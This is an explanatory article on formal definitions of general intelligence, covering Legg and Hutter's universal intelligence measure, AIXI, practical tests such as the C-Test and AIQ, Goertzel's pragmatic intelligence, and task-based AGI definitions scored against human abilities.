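# Formal definitions of general intelligence and the assumptions they build in

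## What a formal definition of intelligence must specify

General intelligence is the ability to handle many different kinds of problem rather than just one. Psychologists use the term for a general ability that seems to underlie a person's performance on very different mental tests. Computer scientists apply it to machines, usually in the phrase artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A formal definition expresses general intelligence mathematically, assigning a number, or at least a rank, to any system, such as a person, a dog or a chess program. Two people who accept the definition and know the same facts must then agree on which system is more intelligent.

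Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of intelligence that rank systems differently. Most of the difference comes from assumptions researchers make before they measure anything.

### Why anyone wants a formula

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", while V. A. C. Henmon also included knowledge already possessed. In 1923, Edwin Boring identified intelligence with whatever intelligence tests measure. Among the AI researchers, Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems, and Ray Kurzweil's definition requires the best use of limited resources, including time.

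These definitions disagree about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. It does well by Minsky's wording because it solved a hard problem. It does very badly by Woodrow's because it could not acquire any capacity. If the rules of chess had changed slightly, it would have been useless until its engineers modified it. Henmon's wording has a different problem, which is that a library possesses a great deal of knowledge. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) asks whether that makes a library intelligent.

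Legg and Hutter think many of the 71 definitions say the same thing in different words, and they summarize them in one sentence, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". They also grant that it is hard to argue for any definition as the objectively correct one. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023) concludes instead that existing definitions are not all about the same thing. Minsky's and Woodrow's definitions conflict on whether Deep Blue is intelligent, and no rewording will reconcile them, which suggests that the second view is closer to the truth.

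But some disputes narrow once someone states them carefully. One is whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult can do more. Legg and Hutter treat this as a question of how soon the agent must cope with a problem: at once, after a little practice, or only eventually. The disagreement is then about which time scale to use, and anyone who writes a formula must choose one explicitly.

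AGI has the same problem. The executives who announced its arrival in September 2026 named no definition, test or threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a typical claim against rival definitions. The claim was that generative AI is already AGI because it outdoes a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It could meet a definition based on task performance, but it did not meet definitions based on a full profile of human abilities or on efficiency in learning. Under a definition based on replacing human labor, the claim could not be judged without evidence about jobs. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme rated the systems it covered as "Emerging", a low level. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, from studies published in 2024 and 2025, and today's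 systems are much stronger, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date. How much they differ by definition is more informative. Aguilera Briones also notes that "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

Other one-sentence definitions have deeper problems. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) examines two popular ones. "A system that can solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, because some well-posed problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running, have no general solution by computer. If the definition is restricted to problems that a system could solve, its content lies entirely in the choice of those problems. "A system that can learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally well on average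 when every possible pattern in the data counts equally. A method can do better than others only by assuming that some patterns are more likely.

Researchers also have a practical reason to want a formal definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that dictionary definitions give them nothing to measure or act on. He suggests that AI has made its clearest progress on narrow tasks, perhaps because those were the only tasks where researchers could state the goal precisely enough to tell whether a new system was closer to it.

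### A definition is not a test

A formula can be exact and still be impossible to compute. Legg and Hutter admit this is true of their measure, and they defend it with a comparison to randomness.

Under Per Martin-Löf's exact definition, an infinite sequence is random if, roughly, it has no regularity that would allow it to be compressed. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests, which may still miss a pattern. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could construct a sequence that follows a fixed rule, passes them all, and therefore counts as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is better to define the concept cleanly and accept that the tests are imperfect.

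Boring's definition of intelligence mistakenly equates it with performance on intelligence tests. A program made of separate routines for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might earn a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else. A person's score is much better evidence of wider ability. As Chollet observes, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some more general ability to learn it. A chess program may play well because its developers used their own general ability to work out how.

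Unlike definitions of randomness, definitions of intelligence have not converged. Defining a random sequence by its lack of regularity picks out the same sequences as defining it by its incompressibility, which is a good reason to think that mathematicians have found the right concept. Legg and Hutter's definition gives testers a precise ideal to aim for, even if their tests fall short of it, but its precision is no evidence that it is the right ideal.

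### Agents, environments and two coins

Comparing a dog with a chess program requires a setting that fits both. Legg and Hutter use the setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever responds to them. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 indicating how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, and the next round begins.

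The exchange builds up a history of observations, rewards and actions. Formally, the agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given the history so far. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Neither rule specifies what is inside the agent, which could be a neural network, a lookup table or a human pressing buttons.

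The definition includes a reward because the agent has to find out what its goal is. Explaining a goal in words works for adult humans but not for dogs, so dog trainers use treats. Likewise, the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with their Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads (0, 1 or 2). A correct guess wins both coins. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is 1 dollar or 0. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. So an agent that always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average, and no strategy does better.

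Suppose instead that each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads then come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%. The agent that always guesses 1 now averages only 32 cents a round, while an agent that keeps count and switches its guess will approach 64 cents. With fair coins, the counting agent has no advantage and may even earn slightly less if an early run of heads makes it switch its guess. Which agent is better depends on how often one expects the coins to be biased.

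Which agent does better also depends on how long they play. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640 and stays ahead after that. So what counts as doing well depends on a scoring rule as well as the environment, and the two together make a task.

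### Weighting, and the length of a description

A formal definition that combines results from many environments into one number must specify how much each environment counts. If there are infinitely many environments, some must count for more than others, because equal weights above zero would add up to infinity and weights of zero would add up to zero.

Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58 for k = 5. The data don't rule out 58, but people reject it because the formula is needlessly complicated.

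"Simple" needs a measure, and the usual one is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it with a loop. A trillion binary digits from coin tosses will almost certainly have no such shortcut, and the shortest program will be about as long as the string itself. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A program can also simulate an environment, so environments have a K too. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight.

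No program can compute K for every string, because that would require knowing which of the shorter candidate programs will ever finish running, and no general method can determine this. Also, a complex environment is not necessarily hard. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing performs perfectly.

The length of a program also depends on the language. A game that takes hundreds of lines in one programming language might take a single line in another that has a command for it. Defining K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and measuring all lengths in its language. Changing the machine has a limited effect on K, because anyone who moves to a new machine can write an interpreter for the old one, and K then grows by at most the length of that interpreter,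 whatever the object. Still, Legg and Hutter concede that a change of reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher.

### The five blanks

Every definition of general intelligence has to specify five things, explicitly or implicitly. Majumdar's framework sets out four of them, and the fifth comes from Chollet.

1. Which tasks count? The answer might be every computable environment, or a list of human mental abilities, or paid work.
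2. How much does each task count? The weighting also sets the exchange rate between breadth and depth. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate, as Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes. A single score for both has to trade one quality against the other.
3. What is success? This covers the goal, who or what supplies it, and over what stretch of time the score accumulates.
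4. What may the system use? Majumdar lists computation, memory, number of attempts, time and outside tools. Leaving this blank empty amounts to allowing everything.
5. Does the score reward performance, or learning? Chollet argues that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a given task, so skill alone reveals little about the system's power to deal with something new.

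Majumdar proves that a definition of general intelligence must specify how much weight each task gets. Any agent that does well on one task and badly on another will pass if all the weight is on the first task and fail if it is all on the second. "This system is AGI" therefore has no definite truth value until someone states the weights. The proof is almost trivial, and it relies on weightings that nobody would propose. It leaves open the much harder question of whether all the *reasonable* weightings might agree about a given system.

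Three families of definition make these choices differently. Universal intelligence measures add up performance over a vast space of environments, giving simpler ones more weight. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) summarizes the work of Legg and Hutter and of AI evaluation specialist José Hernández-Orallo in this way. Definitions by performance on a chosen range of tasks start from a list that somebody considers important, as *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does with the breadth and depth of human cognitive skills. Definitions by skill-acquisition efficiency, the best known being Chollet's, measure how much new skill a system gains from its initial knowledge and the experience it receives.

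### An invented example

A small example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on what a definition specifies. The shortest descriptions of three tasks, A, B and C, take 2, 4 and 7 bits on some fixed reference machine. Three imaginary systems attempt them. The Specialist can do only task C. The Learner is good at the simpler tasks and weak on C. The Searcher gets its results by trying huge numbers of possibilities, which takes a lot of computation.

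| | Specialist | Learner | Searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A (2 bits) | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Success rate on B (4 bits) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Success rate on C (7 bits) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Computation per task (units) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

The Searcher beats the Learner on every task but uses a hundred times the computation. The Specialist does very badly on two of the three tasks but beats the others on the third, which has the longest description. These results alone don't determine which system is the most intelligent. Ranking them requires a weight for each task and a decision about whether computation matters. Scoring learning would also require data on what each system knew at the start and how much practice it had, which the table doesn't include.

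## Universal intelligence: success in every computable environment

Ranking the Specialist, the Learner and the Searcher requires a weight for each task and a standard of success. Legg and Hutter choose both with as little reference to human beings as they can. Their measure, universal intelligence, written Υ (capital upsilon), covers every environment that a computer could simulate. To define it, they translate their one-sentence summary of intelligence, "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into mathematics phrase by phrase.

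The summary deliberately mentions no mental faculties. A statement signed by 52 experts on intelligence lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, among others. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that can't plan will do badly in environments where planning helps, so it will score lower even though the definition never mentions planning. The same is true of any useful capacity that humans lack.

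### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter measure "achieving goals" by the total reward an agent can expect to collect in an environment. Over an endless run that total could be infinite, and then any two agents that kept earning something would tie. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this by discounting, which multiplies a reward by some factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every round of waiting. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that is ten rounds away counts for about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred rounds away counts for just over 0.004. An agent that maximizes this discounted total will not plan much further than 20 rounds ahead. A larger γ extends the horizon, but for every horizon some task requires a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence that did not depend on the choice of γ.

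They solve this by admitting only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. One environment may give rewards early and another late, so the relative weight of early and late rewards is built into each environment, and nobody has to choose γ. The expected total for agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), then always lies between 0 and 1.

For the "wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter use every computable environment, meaning every probabilistic rule for producing observations and rewards whose probabilities a program can calculate. Without this restriction, most environments would have no finite description, so no computer could run them, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. There are infinitely many computable environments, with no upper limit on their complexity. They can also involve chance. For example, a very short program can calculate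 the probability of each outcome in a series of fair coin tosses, even though no program can predict the results.

The weights come from Occam's razor. An agent sees only what has happened so far, never the rule behind its environment, and Legg and Hutter want a measure on which agents that guess the simplest rule score higher on average.

The words "on average" matter because an intelligent choice can turn out badly in a single environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots. A dim player who had never noticed the pattern might say no and live, yet saying yes was still the intelligent choice. A sum over many environments can reflect this,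 because a game whose pattern changes at round 13 generally takes longer to describe than one whose pattern holds, so it counts for less.

Legg and Hutter weight each environment by its complexity, not its difficulty. They call a problem difficult when even its simplest good solution is complex, so their example of an intricate environment that always gives full reward is complex but easy. They don't weight by difficulty because Occam's razor applies to models of the whole environment, including the parts that don't affect reward.

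Putting the pieces together gives the formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ sums the agent's expected total reward over all computable environments whose total reward is capped at 1, weighting each environment μ by 2^(−K(μ)). The programs that define K belong to a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another. This keeps the weights from summing to more than 1, so Υ can't exceed 1 either.

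Most later disputes over Υ concern the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The formula allows some adjustment to the weights. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that anyone who wants scores to reflect knowledge of the actual world can measure complexity relative to that knowledge.

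### Scoring some agents

The formula gives tasks A, B and C weights of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/128. With the three invented systems' success rates standing in for V, the Specialist scores 1/128, or about 0.008. The Learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.7/16 + 0.2/128, or about 0.270, and the Searcher scores 1/4 + 0.9/16 + 0.6/128, or about 0.311. A perfect system would score 0.320. Most of that comes from task A, and a system that could do only A would score 32 times as much as the Specialist. The Searcher's heavy use of computation doesn't lower its score, because Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource use out of the formula.

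Legg and Hutter apply the formula to a series of example agents. The weakest picks its actions at random. It still collects reward in environments that reward any action, but it exploits no regularity, however simple, so its Υ is low. Deep Blue also has a very low Υ, for the same reason as the Specialist. It can only play chess, which has a fairly long description and therefore a small weight.

Legg and Hutter also consider a very basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. In 90% of rounds it takes the action with the best record, and in the other 10% it acts at random. They argue that this agent would beat the random one in almost every environment, because almost all of them have some regularity that the table can capture. They also expect it to beat Deep Blue overall.

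Two small games show what the table learner misses. In the first, the agent can go up or down, and it earns a reward only if its action differs from its previous one. The reward in round k is 2^(−k), so the total stays below 1. The best strategy is to alternate, but the table learner has no record of its last move. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn to alternate.

The second game takes place on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k earns 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k). Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that maximizes only its next reward stays at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb. Legg and Hutter's next agent climbs because it adds up its estimates for the next two rewards.

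Each new agent in the series generalizes the one before, and Legg and Hutter conclude informally, without a calculation, that Υ goes up each time. But an agent with more memory takes longer to fill its larger table, so it could do worse in environments where the smaller table was enough. Legg and Hutter admit that with more complex agents it is usually hard to establish which has the higher Υ. They don't place humans on the scale. People should manage extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialized for processing human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

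### AIXI, the highest possible score

AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter had devised earlier, achieves the highest possible Υ when AIXI and Υ are defined on the same reference machine. It starts by giving every computable environment μ a prior probability of 2^(−K(μ)). As its history grows, it shifts probability toward the environments that made that history likely. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weighs each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

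That result is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier theory, which he had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. Theorems about AIXI's performance are better evidence that it deserves its place. Hutter proved that it converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Such environments include prediction and classification problems, repeated choices among slot machines with unknown payouts, and a large class of environments in which the agent can always recover from a mistake. Legg and Hutter take such results to prove that agents with very high Υ are extremely powerful and general.

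Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit how long AIXI may take to reach the promised performance. They add that the choice of reference machine may matter a great deal in small environments, and Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that a bad choice can make AIXI behave very badly. AIXI is also uncomputable, so programmers can only approximate it. One approximation learned to play tic-tac-toe and a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, working out the rules from rewards alone.

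### From the formula to a test

Years earlier, in 1998, Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado had turned a relative of Υ into a working test, the C-Test, which uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It continues with g, because a series running forward in steps of two (a, c, e, g) alternates with one running backward through the alphabet (a, z, y, x). Each sequence was chosen to have one explanation much simpler than any other, which makes the answers unambiguous and less sensitive to the reference machine.

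The complexity figures come from Kt, a variant of K proposed by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the running time adds about as much as one more bit of length. This makes the measure computable, because once a search has found one program that prints the sequence, it can abandon any other program that has already run too long to beat it. The search can still be enormous. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, report that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-Test required running more than 2 trillion programs.

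People's scores on the C-Test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe showed that a fairly simple specialized program could do reasonably well on some common IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this to mean that the C-Test measures at most part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter object that someone taking the test only watches a pattern and never has to act or explore.

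Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test that would work for a chimpanzee, a person or a program, but found that sampling environments by Υ's weights would not work. By their estimate, about 16 very simple environments would carry 95% of the total weight, so a genius who was poor at simple things would score badly. Many environments also could not distinguish between agents, because the reward never depends on what the agent does. Others might take hours to respond to each action.

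Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "anytime" test changes most of this. It uses only environments in which an agent's actions can always still affect its reward. Rewards run from −1 to 1, balanced so that random behavior earns 0 in the long run, and the measure of complexity includes the environment's slowest response. The test begins with the simplest environments and a time limit of one microsecond. The limit grows by half after each environment, passing one second after about 35, so even a slow agent eventually has time to act. The complexity level changes in proportion to the agent's average reward, rising by half after a perfect score and halving after the worst possible one. An agent can return to easier levels only by taking losses that lower its final score, which is the average over all the environments it has played. The examiner can stop the test at any moment and still have an estimate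 of the agent's intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compare the test to a random collection of video games that get harder as the player succeeds.

The first comparison of people with an algorithm used a simplified version without the adaptive part. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) recruited 20 research students and staff from a university department. Each played seven short games on a network of three to nine cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, moved around the network in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards, and the player had to work out which was which and where to go. The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation, much like Legg and Hutter's table learner.

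People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, so the measure of complexity did capture some of the difficulty. The comparison slightly favored Q-learning, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had picked its settings from 400 combinations by testing them on similar games. But they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they concluded that the test had failed to reflect a real difference. They suspected the cause was the choice of environments, which favored simple patterns and left no room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness similarly suggest that algorithms are well suited to the randomly generated patterns in these games.

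Another possible reading is that people really aren't much better than simple algorithms across environments of this kind, as Legg and Hutter had half expected. The researchers did not seriously consider it. Insa Cabrera's 2011 master's thesis from the same project, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, made it a criterion of success that differences in score should match the real differences one would expect. By 2013, *On the universality of cognitive tests* said that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". That verdict is sensible, but it relies on a prior judgment that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and the researchers discounted the scores when they conflicted with that judgment.

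Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), avoids computing K by sampling environments. It generates random bits until they form a complete program, treats that program as an environment, and repeats this thousands of times. A program that is one bit longer is half as likely to come up, so short programs dominate without explicit weighting. The agent's score is its average reward. The test gives only the length of one program that produces each environment, not the environment's true complexity.

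The reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness chose it because nearly any string of symbols is easy to turn into a valid program. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance, and cut off any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. Rewards range from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, which gives a randomly acting agent an AIQ of zero.

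They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds per program, the order from worst to best was:

1. Random, at zero.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes.
3. Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which in addition adjusts its own learning rate.
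6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI.

Legg and Veness expected this order. Giving MC-AIXI more search effort consistently raised its score, while letting it build larger models of the world stopped helping fairly soon. The results also held up under small changes to the BF machine, such as more symbols on its tape. The sampled environments were less trivial than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate might suggest. Somewhat under 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many of those with around 30 looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. But the results cover only one reference machine and a small family of learning algorithms. Legg and Veness call them a single data point, though they take some comfort in BF being the first machine they tried.

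Direct applications to language models are still rare. The older C-Test suits them better than BF games do, since a model can continue a letter sequence in text. *Artificiality's First Exam: An LLM-Referenced C-test for Supraintelligence* (2026) takes up this test.

Legg and Hutter's survey describes Matt Mahoney's proposal to measure machine intelligence by how well a machine compresses text. Good compression requires good prediction. A program that compressed dialogue extremely well could predict which replies were likely, and so could pass for a person in a typed conversation, as the Turing test demands. At the time, the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, and people needed about 1. Legg and Hutter doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. That doubt now looks weaker, because developers have since built general-purpose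 systems by training models to predict text and then training them further. But predicting text is passive, and a high Υ also requires an agent to explore and choose its actions well.

### Is the definition realistic?

The most obvious objection to Υ is that nobody can compute it, but this now looks like one of the less serious problems with the definition. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not be a test, and that testers can replace K with a measure that takes running time into account, such as Kt. The C-Test already used such a measure, and AIQ later worked without measuring complexity at all. A finite sample of environments can't guarantee how an agent will behave in the rest, but every test has this limit.

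Someone might also object that the real world isn't computable, in which case Υ leaves out the environment that matters most. Legg and Hutter reply that no law in standard physics requires the world to be uncomputable. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) could calculate their probabilities given enough time. Quantum computers are faster at some problems, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer can't. If physicists did find an uncomputable process, theorists could try to rebuild Υ on a stronger model of computation. Even without that change, computable approximations of the world would remain very accurate in a huge range of situations, and an agent that handled those well would probably cope with the real world. This reply seems sufficient unless someone finds an uncomputable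 process that matters for everyday success.

The cap on total reward is harder to defend. Legg and Hutter concede that it seems natural for a game such as chess but odd for the universe, which has no notion of reward for particular agents. They say that, strictly, a separate goal system should interpret the state of the world and assign the reward, and the cap would then apply to that system. They treat the goal system as part of the environment for convenience. They don't want to put it inside the agent, because an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum.

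Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think the cap on total reward does harm. An environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterward satisfies the cap but is useless as a test. More generally, they argue that delaying a large share of a limited total reward takes a longer description, so simpler environments tend to give most of it early. Agents then have to collect what reward they can before they have learned much.

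Both their test and AIQ dropped the cap. Legg and Veness also had a practical reason, since they couldn't know in advance whether a randomly generated program would stay within it. They used trials of fixed length instead, which meant choosing a number of rounds and so reintroduced the choice of time scale that Legg and Hutter had tried to eliminate. This choice affected the ranking. MC-AIXI came first after 100,000 rounds but lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model of the world takes a long time to learn. Υ has no setting for the number of rounds, but its weights still affect how much early success counts relative to late success, because that depends on which reward schedules have short descriptions.

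## Performance on a chosen range of tasks

Υ adds up an agent's performance over every computable environment, including countless environments that nobody will ever encounter. A hospital choosing diagnostic software has no use for that total, because it needs to know how well the software works with patients. Many definitions of general intelligence similarly measure performance only on a chosen set of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters.

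Deriving the weights from simplicity requires human judgment, just as choosing them by hand does, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, which somebody has to pick. The researchers who distrusted a test on which people only tied with Q-learning evidently already had some idea of which tasks should count. A definition that states such an idea openly lets critics dispute it, and is easier to turn into a test because nobody has to estimate K.

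### Goals, environments and time scales

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, formalizes this approach as pragmatic general intelligence, which generalizes Υ. Legg and Hutter treat the goal as part of the environment, but Goertzel separates the two. A goal g is a rule that turns the history so far into a reward, and the agent receives the current goal as an extra input. An agent in the same kitchen can then be scored separately on making coffee and on finding a leak.

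Anyone who uses the definition has to supply three things:

- ν(μ), the weight of environment μ.
- γ(g, μ), the weight of goal g in environment μ. Landing safely can count for a lot in a cockpit and nothing in a kitchen.
- τ(g, μ, n), which is 1 if it makes sense to judge goal g in environment μ over n rounds, and 0 if it doesn't.

V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward that agent π can expect while pursuing goal g in environment μ during the time interval T. The agent's pragmatic general intelligence is then

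Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, |T|) · V(π, μ, g, T)

where |T| is the length of the interval and the sum runs over all environments, goals and intervals. Without Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward the sum might be infinite, so Goertzel restricts the definition to cases where it converges. Setting ν(μ) to 2^(−K(μ)) and giving each environment a single built-in goal brings back something close to Υ.

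Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing a time scale. Goertzel asks for one per goal, which seems more natural, since a chess move takes minutes and bringing up a child takes years. But τ also has a side effect on the weights, because a goal that people could sensibly judge over many intervals enters the sum many times and so counts for more.

Suppose a company gives tasks A, B and C weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, with one goal and one interval for each. The Specialist then scores 0.40, the Learner scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.52, and the Searcher scores 0.79. The agents rank in the same order as under Υ, but the Specialist now gets 40% of a perfect score, up from about 2%. Moving 0.1 of the weight from B to C would put the Specialist ahead of the Learner, 0.50 to 0.47. The formula still doesn't penalize the Searcher for its heavy computation, though Goertzel has a second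 version that divides by the resources an agent uses.

A score of 0.40 doesn't show that the Specialist can do only one thing, so Goertzel defines intellectual breadth separately. He finds the share of an agent's weighted success that comes from each task, then calculates the entropy of those shares, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread. (He adjusts success for resource use as before, but that makes no difference here because each system uses the same amount of computation on every task.) The Specialist's breadth is 0 bits, the Learner's is 1.24 and the Searcher's is 1.36, out of a possible 1.58. Breadth means little by itself, because an agent that succeeds 1% of the time at everything is exactly as broad as one that always succeeds. Goertzel doesn't think any single number captures intelligence, and offers Π only as a measure of skill at achieving goals.

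### How the well-known definitions choose their tasks

Goertzel leaves ν and γ for others to specify. The best-known definitions of AGI can be read as attempts to do so, although their proponents rarely describe them that way.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights tasks by their economic value, and wages are at least a rough record of what people want done. But "most" could refer to occupations, hours or total pay, and the choice might change whether a system qualifies. Unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children, counts for nothing. The weights also change over time, since a task may make up a smaller share of the economy once machines can do it cheaply.

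*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, rejects all economic definitions. It mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered counting a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit, and replies that the iPhone makes billions without being generally intelligent. This is a good argument against a profit threshold but a much weaker one against the charter's wording, because an iPhone can't outperform people at most kinds of work.

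Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), which Legg helped write, grades a system's performance by comparing it with people's. A system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, "Competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it beats everyone. Generality is rated separately, and a general system has to reach its level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Competent AGI is the level closest to what most people had previously meant by "AGI", and Aguilera Briones reports that no public system had reached it by 2025. Percentiles put chess and translation on a common scale without anyone having to decide how a chess score converts to a translation score. But they don't determine which tasks belong in the range, and the paper doesn't give a fixed list.

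DeepMind has since moved toward a profile of separate cognitive abilities, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology and business site Huxiu. Huxiu considers four definitions mutually incompatible: DeepMind's profile, OpenAI's economic value, Chollet's efficiency in learning, and Anthropic's acceleration of scientific research.

### Ten human abilities at 10% each

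Hendrycks and colleagues have worked out the cognitive approach in the most detail. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by analyzing which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together across people. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow its outline. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

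| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain consists of narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for working out an unstated rule from feedback. One planning task is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities, given which of them have direct flights. To test long-term memory storage, a user might ask the model to summarize the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before. GPT-5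 got no points for storage, and neither GPT-5 nor GPT-4 got any of the 4 points for avoiding made-up facts.

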